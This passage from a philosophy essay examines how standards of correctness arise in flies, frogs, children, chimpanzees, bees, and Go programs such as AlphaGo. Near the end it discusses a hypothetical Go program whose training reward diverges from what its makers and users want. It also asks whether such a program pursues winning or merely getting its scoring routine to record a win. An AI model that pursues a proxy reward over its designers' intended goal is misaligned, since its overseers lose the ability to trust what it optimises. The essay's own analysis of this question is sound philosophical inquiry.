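Millikan calls the formula a proximal rule because it concerns the fly's response to what reaches its eyes. It is a means of following a distal rule, "If you see a female, catch it." A male that darts after a pebble turns exactly as the formula requires but doesn't catch a female.

Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't establish what a rule like the distal one is about. His example was a frog, which snaps at flies but also at lead pellets. If nearly all the small dark moving things around the frog's ancestors were flies, snapping at such things fed them exactly as well as snapping at flies, because the same snaps did both. Similarly, we could say that male hoverflies bred because they caught small dark moving things, in which case a male that caught a pebble would have succeeded.

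Millikan answers that only the males that caught females became ancestors. This is more convincing for hoverflies than for frogs. Most of what a male hoverfly chases isn't a female, so the species' history includes many chases after other things, none of which produced young. For the frog, the two descriptions almost always fit the same things, so the choice between them depends on which property of the flies kept frogs alive, and that was being nourishing rather than being dark.

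Karen Neander, who also based content on biological function, drew nearly the opposite conclusion about the frog. Its visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, and responding to these helped frogs to eat. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore unlucky, but its visual system has worked correctly, because it has detected what it is for detecting.

According to *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, Fodor later argued that biologists have to run experiments to find out which of several correlated traits mattered, but natural selection has no way of doing this. But the experiments discover something that was already true. Fur, for example, kept people warm before anyone compared it with other linings. *Darwin and Disjunction* replies to Fodor from foraging theory, the study of how animals search for food. This theory can generalise only if we describe an animal's states as solutions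 to problems that selection posed. Not every description does that, because the problem frogs faced was finding food, not finding dark things as such.

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have attempted an answer, but still counts the objection among those that nobody has satisfactorily met. The objection is most damaging to theories meant to specify exactly what the frog or the fly represents. To show that a fly can go wrong, it may be enough that its eyes can fail to pick out small moving things and its chase can fail to reach a female. The history supports both standards, so when we ask whether the male with the pebble made a mistake, we have to say which part of the chase we mean.

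### Only a label?

Kusch objects that functions don't provide norms in the literal sense. He argues that a norm needs an authority who introduced it and who sanctions deviation, and that evolution has no such authority. Pelland (2019), in *Grounding Normativity in Biology*, replies that Kusch assumes this without arguing for it, and asks what makes the authority's sanctions correct. If that takes a further authority, we get the same regress as with the onlookers with sticks. Pelland also points out that nobody assigned "LOL" its normal use. This is a good reply to the requirement that someone introduce the norm, but a weaker reply to the requirement for sanctions, because people do tease their parents for using "LOL" wrongly.

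A better example from Millikan is jackstraws, a game in which players try to lift one straw from a pile without moving the others. Someone who plays by different rules from everybody else may be wrong about which game they are playing. Someone whose hand slips fails differently, because whether the other straws moved doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. Saying something false is like the slip. A defender of the practice view could answer that unmoved straws matter only because there is a practice, and Millikan would say that in the fly's case, its ancestry makes the outcome matter.

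Even so, the fly is under no obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that theories of this kind treat functional "norms" as descriptive, not prescriptive. The mechanism's function may not even benefit the fly, since a male that darts at a bird may be eaten. So functions offer only the weaker kind of standard, which is all the problem of error requires.

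The word "malfunction" is more than a convenient label for biologists if it is convenient because it keeps track of what helped a species to survive, since biologists can then use it wrongly. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, raises a similar problem for a compromise about the content of thoughts. She doubts that the compromise is a real alternative to the positions it was meant to replace, such as naturalism or the view that there are no contents at all, because it risks turning into one of them.

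They may even have been wrong about the hoverfly. In *Hoverfly (Eristalis tenax) pursuit of artificial targets* (2023), Thyselius, Ogawa and colleagues filmed males chasing beads on a fishing line in a transparent box one metre across. The males set off when the bead was anywhere from 6 to 91 centimetres away, and their initial turning speed didn't depend on how fast the bead moved across their view. They rarely touched the smaller beads. In the field, males of this genus often chase intruders away without contact, and often follow a female until she lands before trying to mate. The females also usually fly much slower than 8 metres a second, reaching about 1.5 when fleeing.

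The experiment doesn't refute the formula, because the box may have affected the males. They accelerated far less than they do outdoors and chased a bead only a few times an hour. But the experiment does make it less clear what the fast chases are for, and we can't settle that by deciding how to use a word. If the chases spread because they drove off rivals, a male that chases another male is doing what the mechanism is for, and hasn't mistaken him for a female.

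Biologists perhaps do decide to measure living flies against this history, much as mapmakers decided to measure mountains from sea level. Someone could accept everything about the flies' ancestors and still say that males with the blind spot merely differ from what would have been useful. Accepting the history doesn't commit anyone to calling this a failure, although the history does determine what the failure would be.

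### A fly with no ancestors

A standard of correctness that comes from history doesn't apply to anything without a history. In a well-known thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson forms by chance. If thoughts get their content from a history of evolution and learning, this Swampman either has thoughts without content or has no thoughts. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that this was the most important reason sympathetic colleagues gave when asked why they rejected such theories.

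A hoverfly formed by lightning in the same swamp would turn according to the formula, but the turn would have no purpose. If he had a weak wing and flew in circles, he would not be failing at anything. This is easier to accept than the claim that Swampman can't think about his dinner. Sellars's first dancing bee could not dance badly, for much the same reason, though it was not created by lightning.

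Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, avoid this result by looking for the standard in the living organism. Unlike a rock, an animal has to maintain itself constantly to go on existing, and its parts rely on one another to do so. On this view, the heart is for pumping because the other organs need it to pump now, at a suitable rate. Habits also depend on one another, and an animal strengthens them by acting on them.

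A goal, on this account, is a state towards which an animal's behaviour tends. But if that were all, whatever state the animal ended in would count as its goal, and every animal's final goal would be to die. Barandiaran and Rama therefore add three requirements:

- The goal shapes the behaviour from the start. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street wasn't walking there in order to find it.
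- The animal can adjust on the way, by compensating for disturbances or by trying another route.
- The outcome matters to what it does next. After succeeding it moves on to something else, and after failing it tries again, changes its approach or gives up. A faulty washing machine that repeats its cycle forever does none of this.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an error that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An infant who has found a toy several times in one place watches an adult hide it in another, then reaches for the old place a few seconds later. They count this as a mistake because the habit of reaching there clashes with the goal of getting the toy, and they don't need to know anything about the infant's ancestors to say so.

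By these requirements, the hoverfly's first turn is barely goal-directed. In the outdoor experiments, when a target reversed direction, males took about 90 milliseconds to respond, so the turn itself goes uncorrected. The later part of a chase does better, since the males in the box kept close to a bead by matching its speed. In other cases, the two accounts would probably disagree as follows:

| Case | Millikan | Barandiaran and Rama |
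|---|---|---|
| A male that has always been blind never chases anything | He falls short of the norm for males | He starts no chase, so no chase can fail |
| A rat avoids corn after an infection, and starves | Its avoidance of corn does what it is for | Its avoidance of corn undermines the rat, so something has gone wrong |
| A hoverfly from the swamp keeps losing its target and trying again | It has no function to fail at | It can fail, if its behaviour meets the three requirements |

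The verdict on the rat supports self-maintenance, at least for anyone who thinks a standard for an animal should relate to how well the animal is doing, but mating counts against it. A male hoverfly that never catches a female may feed, hover and live as long as any other, so it is hard to see how his failures damage his own upkeep. A defender could reply that the habit of chasing is part of the organisation the male maintains, but he could maintain that habit by chasing pebbles. Explaining why pebbles are the wrong target seems to require mentioning offspring, and so looking beyond the single living fly.

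### From number sense to addition

Kripke's sceptic asked about "+", a symbol that flies don't use. Millikan compares people who learn arithmetic to a circus poodle that learns to ride a bicycle. The poodle's ancestors never cycled, but it rides on purpose, because its learning mechanisms are for finding ways to get dinner in whatever surroundings it has. Similarly, what we mean by "plus" depends on our learning mechanisms and training. Millikan leaves it to psychologists to find out how these produce a grasp of addition.

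Pelland tries to supply some of the detail. Infants and many other animals have an approximate number system, which estimates quantities but becomes less precise as they grow, and another system that tracks up to four objects. Both systems evolved, so the argument about the quoverfly rule applies to them. We learn to count by connecting number words with the outputs of these systems, and we learn to add by counting. When the sceptic asks whether we were really "quounting", we can eventually appeal to those outputs, which we never had to interpret.

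This would help against the sceptic's original suggestion, since even a rough sense of number is enough to tell 5 marbles from a heap of 68 and 57 more. It would not help if the sceptic had said "126", because an approximate system can't distinguish 125 things from 126 and so can't make one answer right and the other wrong. The exactness has to come from learning to count, and Pelland grants that researchers haven't settled how that works. There is evidence that children master number words above four before they connect them with the approximate system. So the biological answer for exact addition still mostly has to be worked out, although the hoverfly case doesn't depend on it.

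Pelland also suggests that the same feeling of "fit" or "ought" guides us whether a rule comes from evolution or from learning. Infants and animals look longer at events that seem impossible, and Pelland takes this to express a sense that something isn't as it should be. That may be true of infants, but nothing in the hoverfly's chase suggests that he has such a sense. On Millikan's account, a male can fail repeatedly without anything seeming wrong to him.

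## A child and a chimpanzee that sense something is wrong

A hoverfly can apparently fail without noticing. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), Hannah Ginsborg imagines a child who, by contrast, notices that a response fits but can't say why. The child has learned to count by twos by listening to other people and copying them. When she reaches 40 and says 42, someone asks whether she should have said 43 instead. She has no rule to cite, and she may not even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" But she is surprised, and insists that 42 comes next.

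Ginsborg thinks the child is making a claim about what she ought to say, and that this claim doesn't rest on a rule. If she had been taught to add two each time, she could defend 42 by citing that instruction. Instead, she just takes 42 to fit what she has said so far. The same is true of a child who doesn't yet have the concept green but follows an adult's example and sorts green things into a box. She puts in a green spoon and leaves out a blue one, with a sense that the green one belongs there. She can't be applying the rule "put all the green things in the box", because she would need the concept green to understand it.

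### What the parrot lacks

A trainer can teach a parrot to say "green" when it sees something green. Even if every green thing it saw in training was also opaque and inedible, a typical parrot will still say "green" when it sees a green apple or a translucent green cup, because it innately tends to generalise by colour. Ginsborg explains the child's sorting in the same way. Training gets her to sort, and human nature leads her to generalise by colour rather than by some odd mixture of properties. Unlike the parrot, as Ginsborg describes it, the child also takes what she is doing to be fitting.

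This sense of fit doesn't explain why the child says 42. It comes from her natural tendency to go on with 42. Ginsborg still thinks we need the sense of fit to understand how children learn concepts. A child can't acquire the concept green by sorting if she needs the concept before she can sort. But if she sorts only as the parrot does, it is hard to see how getting better at sorting would bring her closer to the concept. Seeing the green things as belonging together is a plausible step between sorting like the parrot and having the concept.

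Ginsborg also uses the sense of fit to answer Kripke's sceptic, because it might supply the "ought" that a bare disposition lacks. On her account, people mean addition by "+" if they are disposed to give sums and take each sum they give to fit their earlier uses of the sign. If they forget to carry and say that 68 + 57 is 115, they haven't done what they were disposed to regard as fitting. Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make the answer a mistake.

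But someone who forgets to carry usually feels that her answer is fine. If the standard were how the answer strikes her at the time, she would be like Wittgenstein's diarist, for whom whatever seems right is right. So the standard has to be what she would find fitting if nothing interfered, which is again a disposition. Smith, who never carries even when well rested, is disposed to answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19, and presumably to find it fitting, so by this standard he hasn't made a mistake. Ginsborg assumes for the purposes of her argument that dispositional theories can deal with cases like his.

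### The child who says 43

Ginsborg wants to explain correctness in terms of fit, so her account would be circular if taking something to fit already meant taking it to be correct. She therefore separates the two. A child who takes 42 to fit needn't think that a playmate who says 43 has made a mistake, because the playmate might be saying a word at random. To see a mistake, the child would have to assume something more, for example that the playmate is also counting by twos. This avoids the circle, but it makes the child's basic attitude weaker than a sense that something is wrong, since she only takes 42 to fit in a way that 43 doesn't.

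Even this attitude seems to require a concept of what is fitting, and a sceptic who asks what someone meant by "plus" could ask about "fitting" too. Ginsborg accepts that the child needs the concept but replies that it is a special case because, unlike our grasp of "green", our grasp of it doesn't seem to depend on going on from examples of how people use the word. She also says her account is only partly reductive, since it explains meaning through an attitude that it leaves unexplained. Kusch thinks people acquire the concept of correctness through teaching and justification, so he could fairly ask how children acquire the concept of what is fitting.

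Another child might feel just as sure of 43, which raises the question of what makes 42 the fitting number. Ginsborg denies that 43 would fit equally well. If a child who had counted by twos up to 40 asked what came next, we would tell her 42 without first finding out which rule she was following, and Ginsborg thinks we would be entitled to. The mere possibility of someone with different intuitions doesn't undermine that entitlement.

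Ginsborg discusses a more difficult case in a footnote. A child asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says "30, 32, 126, 128". She turns out to be listing the neighbours of the Mersenne primes, which are primes one less than a power of two (3, 7, 31, 127). The child may be a genius, but Ginsborg says she owes us an explanation, whereas a child who says 10 does not.

That seems right about which child needs to give an explanation. But Ginsborg's only support for it is what strikes us as fitting, and creatures who naturally went on with 43 could say the same about us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from several critics, that a pattern of responses fits more than one meaning even if we add that each response is as it ought to be. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* argues that there is no reason to prefer Ginsborg's account to the non-reductionism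 of Stroud and McDowell.

Ginsborg's account is more helpful on what it is like to go on without a rule than on which rule someone is following, and the first may be more useful for understanding animals. According to the introduction to *Rules Without Words* (2019), Laura Danón argues that a creature could follow norms if it recognised that a response was appropriate, even if it couldn't think about norms as norms or give reasons. Ginsborg admits that she can't rule out a simpler explanation of the child's behaviour, in which the child is like the parrot but also enjoys an adult's approval. However, the child sticks to 42 when an adult suggests 43, which counts against this explanation, and neither the parrot nor Winch's dog with the sugar does anything comparable.

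### Norms that a group maintains

Kristin Andrews thinks many animals may have an attitude of roughly this kind towards one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four parts of what she calls naïve normativity. An animal has to identify agents, distinguish its own group from others, learn the group's traditions from other members, and be sensitive to whether behaviour is appropriate given those traditions. Andrews thinks there is good evidence that many animals do the first three. She describes the fourth as a tendency to feel bad about violations or good about conformity.

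In more recent work she and others have defined norms without mentioning feelings. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) treats social norms as patterns of conformity that a community maintains by rewarding those who conform or punishing those who don't. On this account, people who all shelter from the rain are not following a norm, because nobody needs to make them do it. The rewards can be mild, such as fitting in better with a group. Keepers introduced two female chimpanzees into a zoo group whose females had a habit of walking with their arms crossed, which slowed them down. One newcomer took up the walk, and some time later she seemed better integrated than the other. With only two animals, we can't tell whether the walk helped her to fit in or she copied it because she was already getting on well with the group.

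This definition goes beyond the simplest form of regularism, because a regularity counts as a norm only if somebody maintains it. But maintaining a pattern can itself be just a regularity, as with the onlookers who hit chess players with sticks. Swarming Mormon crickets eat swarm-mates that stop marching. Westra and colleagues accept that this may count as a norm, though the crickets might be enforcing either "keep marching" or "stay out of reach of the cricket behind you". If they ate one that was marching well, nothing in the definition would make this unjust.

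So the definition is a kind of regularism, with rewards and punishments added. Westra and colleagues can accept this, because they want biologists to be able to identify norms before settling what goes on in animals' minds. A group of animals would have something closer to a wordless practice if its members reacted to a departure because it was a departure, not just because it annoyed or harmed them.

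Sceptics therefore want to see animals punish offences that don't affect them. The clearest evidence so far is from cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer the clients' mucus. Males chase away females that eat the mucus, but the males benefit from this, so they may not be disinterested. Andrews, Westra and Fitzpatrick reply that a norm doesn't require disinterested punishment, and that human cultures differ a good deal in how much they practise it.

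### Seventeen chimpanzees and a television

Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues (2015), in *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, looked for a reaction in bystanders with nothing at stake. Chimpanzees are usually very tolerant of infants. When one attacks an infant in the wild, others may scream, bark in protest or intervene, but these bystanders belong to the same group and may be protecting their own interests. The researchers therefore showed 17 adults and subadults in two Swiss zoos videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees.

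The chimpanzees first got used to a neutral video. Then, for six weeks, they saw each of three violent videos once a week, in varying order. Each video repeated three 20-second scenes for about eight minutes. The table gives the average share of time the chimpanzees spent looking at each video when they first saw it.

| Video | Time spent looking |
|---|---|
| Nut cracking and other neutral behaviour | 5.8% |
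| Chimpanzees killing a small monkey | 5.8% |
| Adult chimpanzees fighting | 7.6% |
| Chimpanzees attacking and killing an infant | 26.6% |

The researchers tested several other explanations for the difference. Novelty doesn't explain it, because both groups had experienced the killing of an infant but neither had seen a hunt. Mothers with dependent young didn't look longer than the others. The neutral video also had infants in it, and the hunting and fighting videos had more frantic movement. The animals looked slightly more while an infant was screaming, but the effect was small and not statistically significant.

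Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees probably responded to the attack on an infant as a violation of what they expect of one another. However, the researchers had also predicted that the infanticide would upset the chimpanzees more than the other videos, and the animals did not scratch, yawn or walk restlessly any more while watching it. The chimpanzees threatened the screen 583 times, but one female, Xindra, made 88% of these threats, though she threatened it most during the infanticide.

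Longer looking shows that something held the animals' attention, perhaps because they didn't expect it. But a person can expect something, in the sense of predicting it, without thinking that it ought to happen. A passenger used to a late bus may look up in surprise when it arrives on time. The hunting video shows that unfamiliarity wasn't enough to hold the chimpanzees' attention, but an attack on an infant might interest them without seeming wrong to them. The researchers suggest that chimpanzees notice violations among strangers but only get upset about them in their own group. This is possible, but the bystanders who have nothing at stake aren't upset, and the group members who are upset may have something at stake.

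Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Chimpanzee normativity*, argues that other evidence adds up to a good initial case that chimpanzees have norms. Chimpanzees in the Taï Forest are reported to share meat according to who took part in the hunt, so a high-ranking male may get less than a lower-ranking one who did more. When a younger playmate's mother is nearby, older chimpanzees give more signals that they are only playing. They don't do this when their own mother is nearby. Fitzpatrick takes this as a sign that they want to be seen following a rule about rough play, though they may only have learned what makes mothers angry.

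He replies to three objections:

- Chimpanzees don't understand the norms they supposedly follow. Fitzpatrick answers that they could represent a norm implicitly, and that this could still cause their behaviour.
- Norms require shared intentionality, the ability to think of what one is doing as something that "we" are doing together. He answers that his model of how chimpanzees learn norms doesn't need it.
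- There is no direct experimental evidence that chimpanzees punish offences against others. He thinks there are reasons to resist the sceptical conclusion.

The first reply is enough for his purposes, since he is asking about psychological mechanisms, but Ginsborg's discussion of the child shows that it leaves out the child's own sense of what is fitting. Ginsborg grants that a representation of the add-two rule might exist somewhere in the child's cognitive system and help explain why the child says 42. But the child has no access to that representation, so she couldn't take 42 to be fitting on the grounds that it accords with it. Similarly, an implicit norm might control a chimpanzee's behaviour without giving it any sense that something is wrong.

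More recent work on unfairness raises the same difficulty. In one experiment, capuchin monkeys that received cucumber while a partner received a grape became less willing to take part, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2024 meta-analysis of tests in which animals accept or reject food found no evidence that they object to inequality, while a 2025 study reported that bonobos respond badly to it. Animals might also protest because the experimenter treated them worse than they expected, whatever the partner got, which would involve a social expectation but not a sense of fairness.

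### A wrong stitch

The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes that norms began with individual skill. A skilled person has an internal model of how an action should go, feels that something is wrong when the result doesn't match, and corrects it. Andrews and Westra (2021), in *If Skill is Normative, Then Norms are Everywhere*, give the example of a knitter who makes a purl stitch where she intended a knit stitch. The mistake irks her even if nobody else sees it. Like Baker and Hacker's Crusoe, who rubs out an extra dot on his wall, she doesn't need anyone to correct her.

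Birch thinks this kind of skill probably arose only in the human lineage, with toolmaking. Andrews and Westra disagree. Chimpanzees take years to learn to catch biting ants with a stick. They have to judge where to stand and choose a stick long enough that the ants don't soon reach the hand, but short enough to handle easily. Danón argued in 2026 that the way chimpanzees choose tools shows some understanding of what a good tool should be like.

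Andrews and Westra then go much further, to honeybees. In a 2005 experiment, researchers caught bees that were about to fly home from a feeder and released them somewhere else. The bees first flew in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. After a few hundred metres they began to search, and once they recognised enough of the landscape they flew straight to the hive. Andrews and Westra say that the bees noticed they were going the wrong way. They add that if bees are also conscious, the mismatch might feel wrong to them, and the bees would then have norms as individuals. They don't claim that bees have social norms.

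The argument makes it hard to restrict norms to people if a norm requires only an internal model and a response to mismatches. But the experiment doesn't show that the bees sensed a mistake in their own behaviour. They first flew in the right direction for a bee leaving the feeder, and this failed because someone had moved them. The mismatch showed that they had not started from the feeder. In this respect they resemble Pavlov's dog when the food doesn't come.

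When what an animal finds doesn't match what it expected, it can change either its behaviour or its expectations. Someone who reaches for a light switch and finds a bare wall may have reached badly, or may have to learn that the switch is somewhere else. Detecting the mismatch doesn't settle which. To sense a mistake, an animal would have to treat its own performance as at fault. A change in behaviour isn't enough to show this, because a thermostat changes its behaviour too. A bad feeling that accompanies the change isn't enough either. Hunger is unpleasant and makes an animal change what it is doing, but a hungry animal hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

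Better evidence would come from cases in which something done badly still gets a good result, or something done well gets a bad one. The knitter dislikes the wrong stitch even if the jumper is just as warm. A chimpanzee that changes its stick after a bite may only be avoiding pain. We would have better reason to think it had a standard for sticks if it threw away one it had made too short, even though the stick was bringing up plenty of ants and the chimpanzee had not been bitten. The evidence would be stronger still if the chimpanzee tried a good stick in an empty nest, kept it, and took it to another nest.

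## A program that plays Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained it to predict human players' moves, using a database of millions of them. It had then played against itself, and reinforcement learning had made it more likely to repeat moves that led to wins.

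AlphaGo had an opponent and an audience who would have recognised an illegal move, unlike the mechanical arms that moved chess pieces with nobody to object. People clearly had a practice of playing Go, but it is less clear whether AlphaGo was itself playing by the rules or only producing moves that people counted as legal and good.

### Two minutes of England

Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, gives reasons on both sides. Unlike the word "tree", which refers to something outside language that grammar doesn't determine, a Go stone or a chess knight refers to nothing outside the game. Its role in the game, which the rules determine, gives it its meaning, so a program that learns this role may have everything essential to the meaning of a move.

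On Wittgenstein's account, however, Lyre thinks that AlphaGo does not play Go. Without a public practice, nothing outside a player controls how she applies the rules, so they are not rules, and AlphaGo does not share in the practice of Go. To show how far this view goes, Lyre quotes an example from Wittgenstein's *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (VI-34). A god creates a country in a wilderness that exists for only two minutes and exactly reproduces a part of England, with everything going on there. One man in it is doing exactly what a mathematician in England does when he calculates. Wittgenstein asks, "Ought we to say that this two-minute-man is calculating?" He also asks whether we could imagine a past and a continuation that would make us call the process something quite different.

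Lyre finds it obvious that Wittgenstein's answer is no. Wittgenstein only asks the questions, though the second suggests that answer, which would also fit his doubts about the chess players whose tribe has no games. But the example doesn't transfer easily to AlphaGo. The man in the two-minute country has other people around him, and even schools, but he lacks a past and a future. AlphaGo's games had both, because people had played Go for thousands of years and went on to study these games. If AlphaGo wasn't playing, the reason must be that it didn't belong to the practice around it.

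One could reply that this doesn't matter, because AlphaGo played within an existing human practice. Lee Sedol answered its moves as he would have answered anyone's, and his losses counted as losses. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game went against very old Go wisdom, but experts found it spectacular, and it soon proved crucial to AlphaGo's win. Nobody took it for an illegal move, and people who know Go could easily tell that it was unusual but not incorrect, whereas the ant's observers had no rules to consult.

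This reply shows that the rules of Go apply to AlphaGo's moves, but the rules of chess also apply to the toddler who pushes a pawn. AlphaGo is closer to the practice than the toddler is, because its moves depend on the rules. DeepMind built the rules in, and the training favoured moves that helped win the game. In Sellars's terms, the moves occur because of their place in the game.

Lyre also accepts that translation programs have an indirect connection to social practice, since they learn from texts that people wrote. AlphaGo has a similar connection, because it first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from the rules and games against itself, and it beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none. If playing Go required a connection to human practice through training data, only AlphaGo would have been playing Go in that match, which would be strange.

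AlphaGo still doesn't take part in Go the way a club member does. If Lee Sedol had placed two stones at once, someone other than AlphaGo would have had to object.

### A machine that fell from the sky

Game programs sometimes make illegal moves because of bugs. In a long footnote to his book, Kripke made a point about what it is for a machine to go wrong, and he developed it in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains the point from a transcript. Kripke was attacking functionalism, one version of which compares mental states to the states of a computer program, but his point applies to machines in general.

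Burgess compares multiplication with "nultiplication", which, like skaddition, differs from the ordinary operation only for numbers too large ever to come up. To say that a calculator is multiplying because it would give the product of those numbers too if it never broke down, we need to know what counts as breaking down. A machine has broken down if it isn't doing what it is supposed to do, and this depends on which program it is supposed to be running. So "is malfunctioning" doesn't by itself describe a physical property of the calculator, although "is malfunctioning as a multiplier" may.

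Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, adds that under some eccentric program, a machine with a stuck gear could be working correctly, and a gear that turned freely would be the fault. One of his readers points out a real example, the fuse, which engineers design to blow.

We rarely notice the problem because we usually know who made a machine and what for. We would not know this about a machine that had fallen from the sky, as Kripke puts it. New Zealand's rules of Go allow players to capture a group of their own stones, and Japan's do not. If a Go program from the sky did this, we could not tell from its moves alone whether it was faulty or was playing by rules like New Zealand's.

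Several of Feser's readers object that an engineer could inspect the circuits. Unlike a record of past moves, this would reveal what the machine will do in new positions, but it would not show which of those moves are faults. *Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* argues, more promisingly, that mechanisms that compensate for disturbances can imply a standard even if no designer had it in mind. If a spare gear took over whenever the first one stuck, we would have a good reason to count the sticking as a fault. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, also argues that a small addition to the standard account of computing a function avoids Kripke's circle. So a machine may not always need a designer in order to have a standard, but it often has no means of compensating for a bug.

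Without the ko rule, two Go players could capture and recapture single stones in the same place forever. The rule forbids a player to retake a stone immediately if that would restore the previous position. Suppose a programmer stores the move number in a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, and this bug makes the program stop checking for ko from move 256 onwards. At move 260, the program retakes a stone and restores the previous position.

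This move is illegal, but the computer has carried out every instruction correctly. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) attribute errors of this kind to the maker and say that such software may work correctly "for the unintended design". The program correctly plays a game in which the ko rule lapses after move 255, which makes it a realistic version of switch chess.

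Suppose another programmer writes the same code on purpose, to test whether a Go website rejects illegal moves. When her program retakes the stone, it is working as it should, but the move is still illegal. So the maker's intention determines whether the program has malfunctioned, and the rules of Go determine whether the move is legal. Both standards come from people. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes it true that the first programmer intended the ordinary ko rule, and she couldn't answer by pointing to her program.

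### One position and three best moves

Nobody at DeepMind specified that AlphaGo should play move 37, so no specification makes that move right or wrong. A standard for learned behaviour has to come from something more general, such as what the system is for.

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that AI systems can pursue goals, but that their designers set those goals. For example, a program that monitors people's mental health may learn for itself which messages are warning signs, and may overestimate the risk in uncertain cases. Overestimating makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. If a system sets goals of its own, Popa counts them as sub-goals that serve the designers' goals. Animals differ because their goals, such as survival, don't come from a research programme.

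In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that learning from feedback can give a system's features functions, much as natural selection does on Millikan's account, but that functions aren't enough for a goal. AlexNet, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, has functions because it received the correct label after each image in training, but it has no goal because its answers had no effect on which image came next. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect the situations it meets afterwards, and it can learn to choose outputs for what they make possible later.

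Q-learning, one method of reinforcement learning, shows how. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it adjusts this estimate in the direction of an error:

error = R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action it rates best there. The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a move earns nothing but leads to a position where the next move earns 10. If γ is 0.9 and the system has learned that the second move is worth 10 but still rates the first at 0, the error for the first move is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the system raises its estimate of that move.

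Butlin concludes that systems trained in this way have goals and are agents. On this account, after the first stage of its training AlphaGo had only the function of predicting human moves. It acquired the goal of winning in the second stage. A network that learned from examples to copy all of AlphaGo's moves would not have this goal, even though it would play identical games. Butlin accepts this result, holding that whether something is an agent depends on its history as well as its current dispositions.

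*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) instead bases a system's function on what people design, deploy or use it to do. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, then that is its function, even if it was trained to predict the next word. The function of a part of the system is whatever it contributes to the system's function, whether or not anyone knows about it. For instance, ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but the minerals still had the function of forming them.

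These standards often agree, but they can differ. Suppose a company wants a program that shows players how to win by as many points as possible. The company trains it by reinforcement learning but, as in AlphaGo's training, rewards only winning, so a half-point win counts as much as a fifty-point win. A school then buys the program to give beginners close games. In one game, the program is 20 points ahead.

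| Source of the standard | What the program is for | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| The makers' goal | Winning by as much as possible | An attack that will probably gain 10 points but might lose the game |
| Training | Winning | A defence that gives up 10 points but makes the win certain |
| Deployment | Giving beginners a close game | A weak move that lets the beginner catch up |

The program defends, and by the training standard it has done well, but the company and the school both have reason to complain. Popa writes that a system's goal comes from its programming and training and that its designers set that goal, but here the training rewarded something other than what the designers wanted.

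The case for deployment is that researchers who study a network's internals usually want to know how its parts contribute to the task people now use it for, and the school may well want to know this too. But if the school decides that its pupils need tougher opponents, defending will no longer be a failure, even though the program hasn't changed. The beekeeper and his neighbour could disagree in the same way about how bees ought to dance. Of the three standards, only the one from training helps explain why the program defends.

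But training doesn't completely determine a goal. Feser, following the philosopher Jeff Buechner, objects that natural selection can't determine which program a brain is running, because another program would always have had the same survival value. Similarly, if the scoring routine never made an error during training, winning and getting the routine to record a win always earned the same reward. Millikan could leave out exceptions that don't help explain past successes, but the recorded win does help explain them, because it triggered the reward. Observing the program in a new setting where the routine scores games incorrectly might show which of the two goals it pursues.

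### Whose mistake is it?

A result can be incorrect by a borrowed standard, even if the thing that produced it has no goal. If a book prints a Go diagram with a stone in the wrong place, the diagram is wrong, but the book wasn't trying to do anything. A system has a goal of its own only if the standard helps to explain what the system does. The program's training provides such a standard, but the makers' hopes and the school's purposes do so only if they shape the program.

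*Machine Intentions* discusses the argument that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. But where a goal came from doesn't determine whose goal it is. A sheepdog herds sheep because people bred and trained it to, and herding them is still the dog's own goal. AlphaGo's goal could likewise be its own, although people invented Go and chose the reward. Popa is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, and the makers may well be responsible for what a program does even if the goal is the program's own.

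If that is right, AlphaGo fails by its own standard when it plays badly and loses a game it was winning. An illegal move may be different. If its makers removed illegal moves from its options during training, legality never affected its reward. If a bug then made it retake a stone illegally, it would break our rule but not fail by its own standard. If illegal moves had lost it games in training, they would also be failures by its own standard.

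A further question is whether AlphaGo could recognise its failures. During the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wrote that it had made a mistake on move 79 but only realised this around move 87. He explained that by "realised" he meant that its estimate of its chances, about 70% at move 79, plunged at move 87. But such an estimate can also fall because the opponent has played brilliantly, and Hassabis, not AlphaGo, traced the trouble back to move 79. Losing a game in training did not necessarily single out the bad move either, since the loss could make all of AlphaGo's moves in that game less likely, including the good ones.

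## A trained agent in a maze

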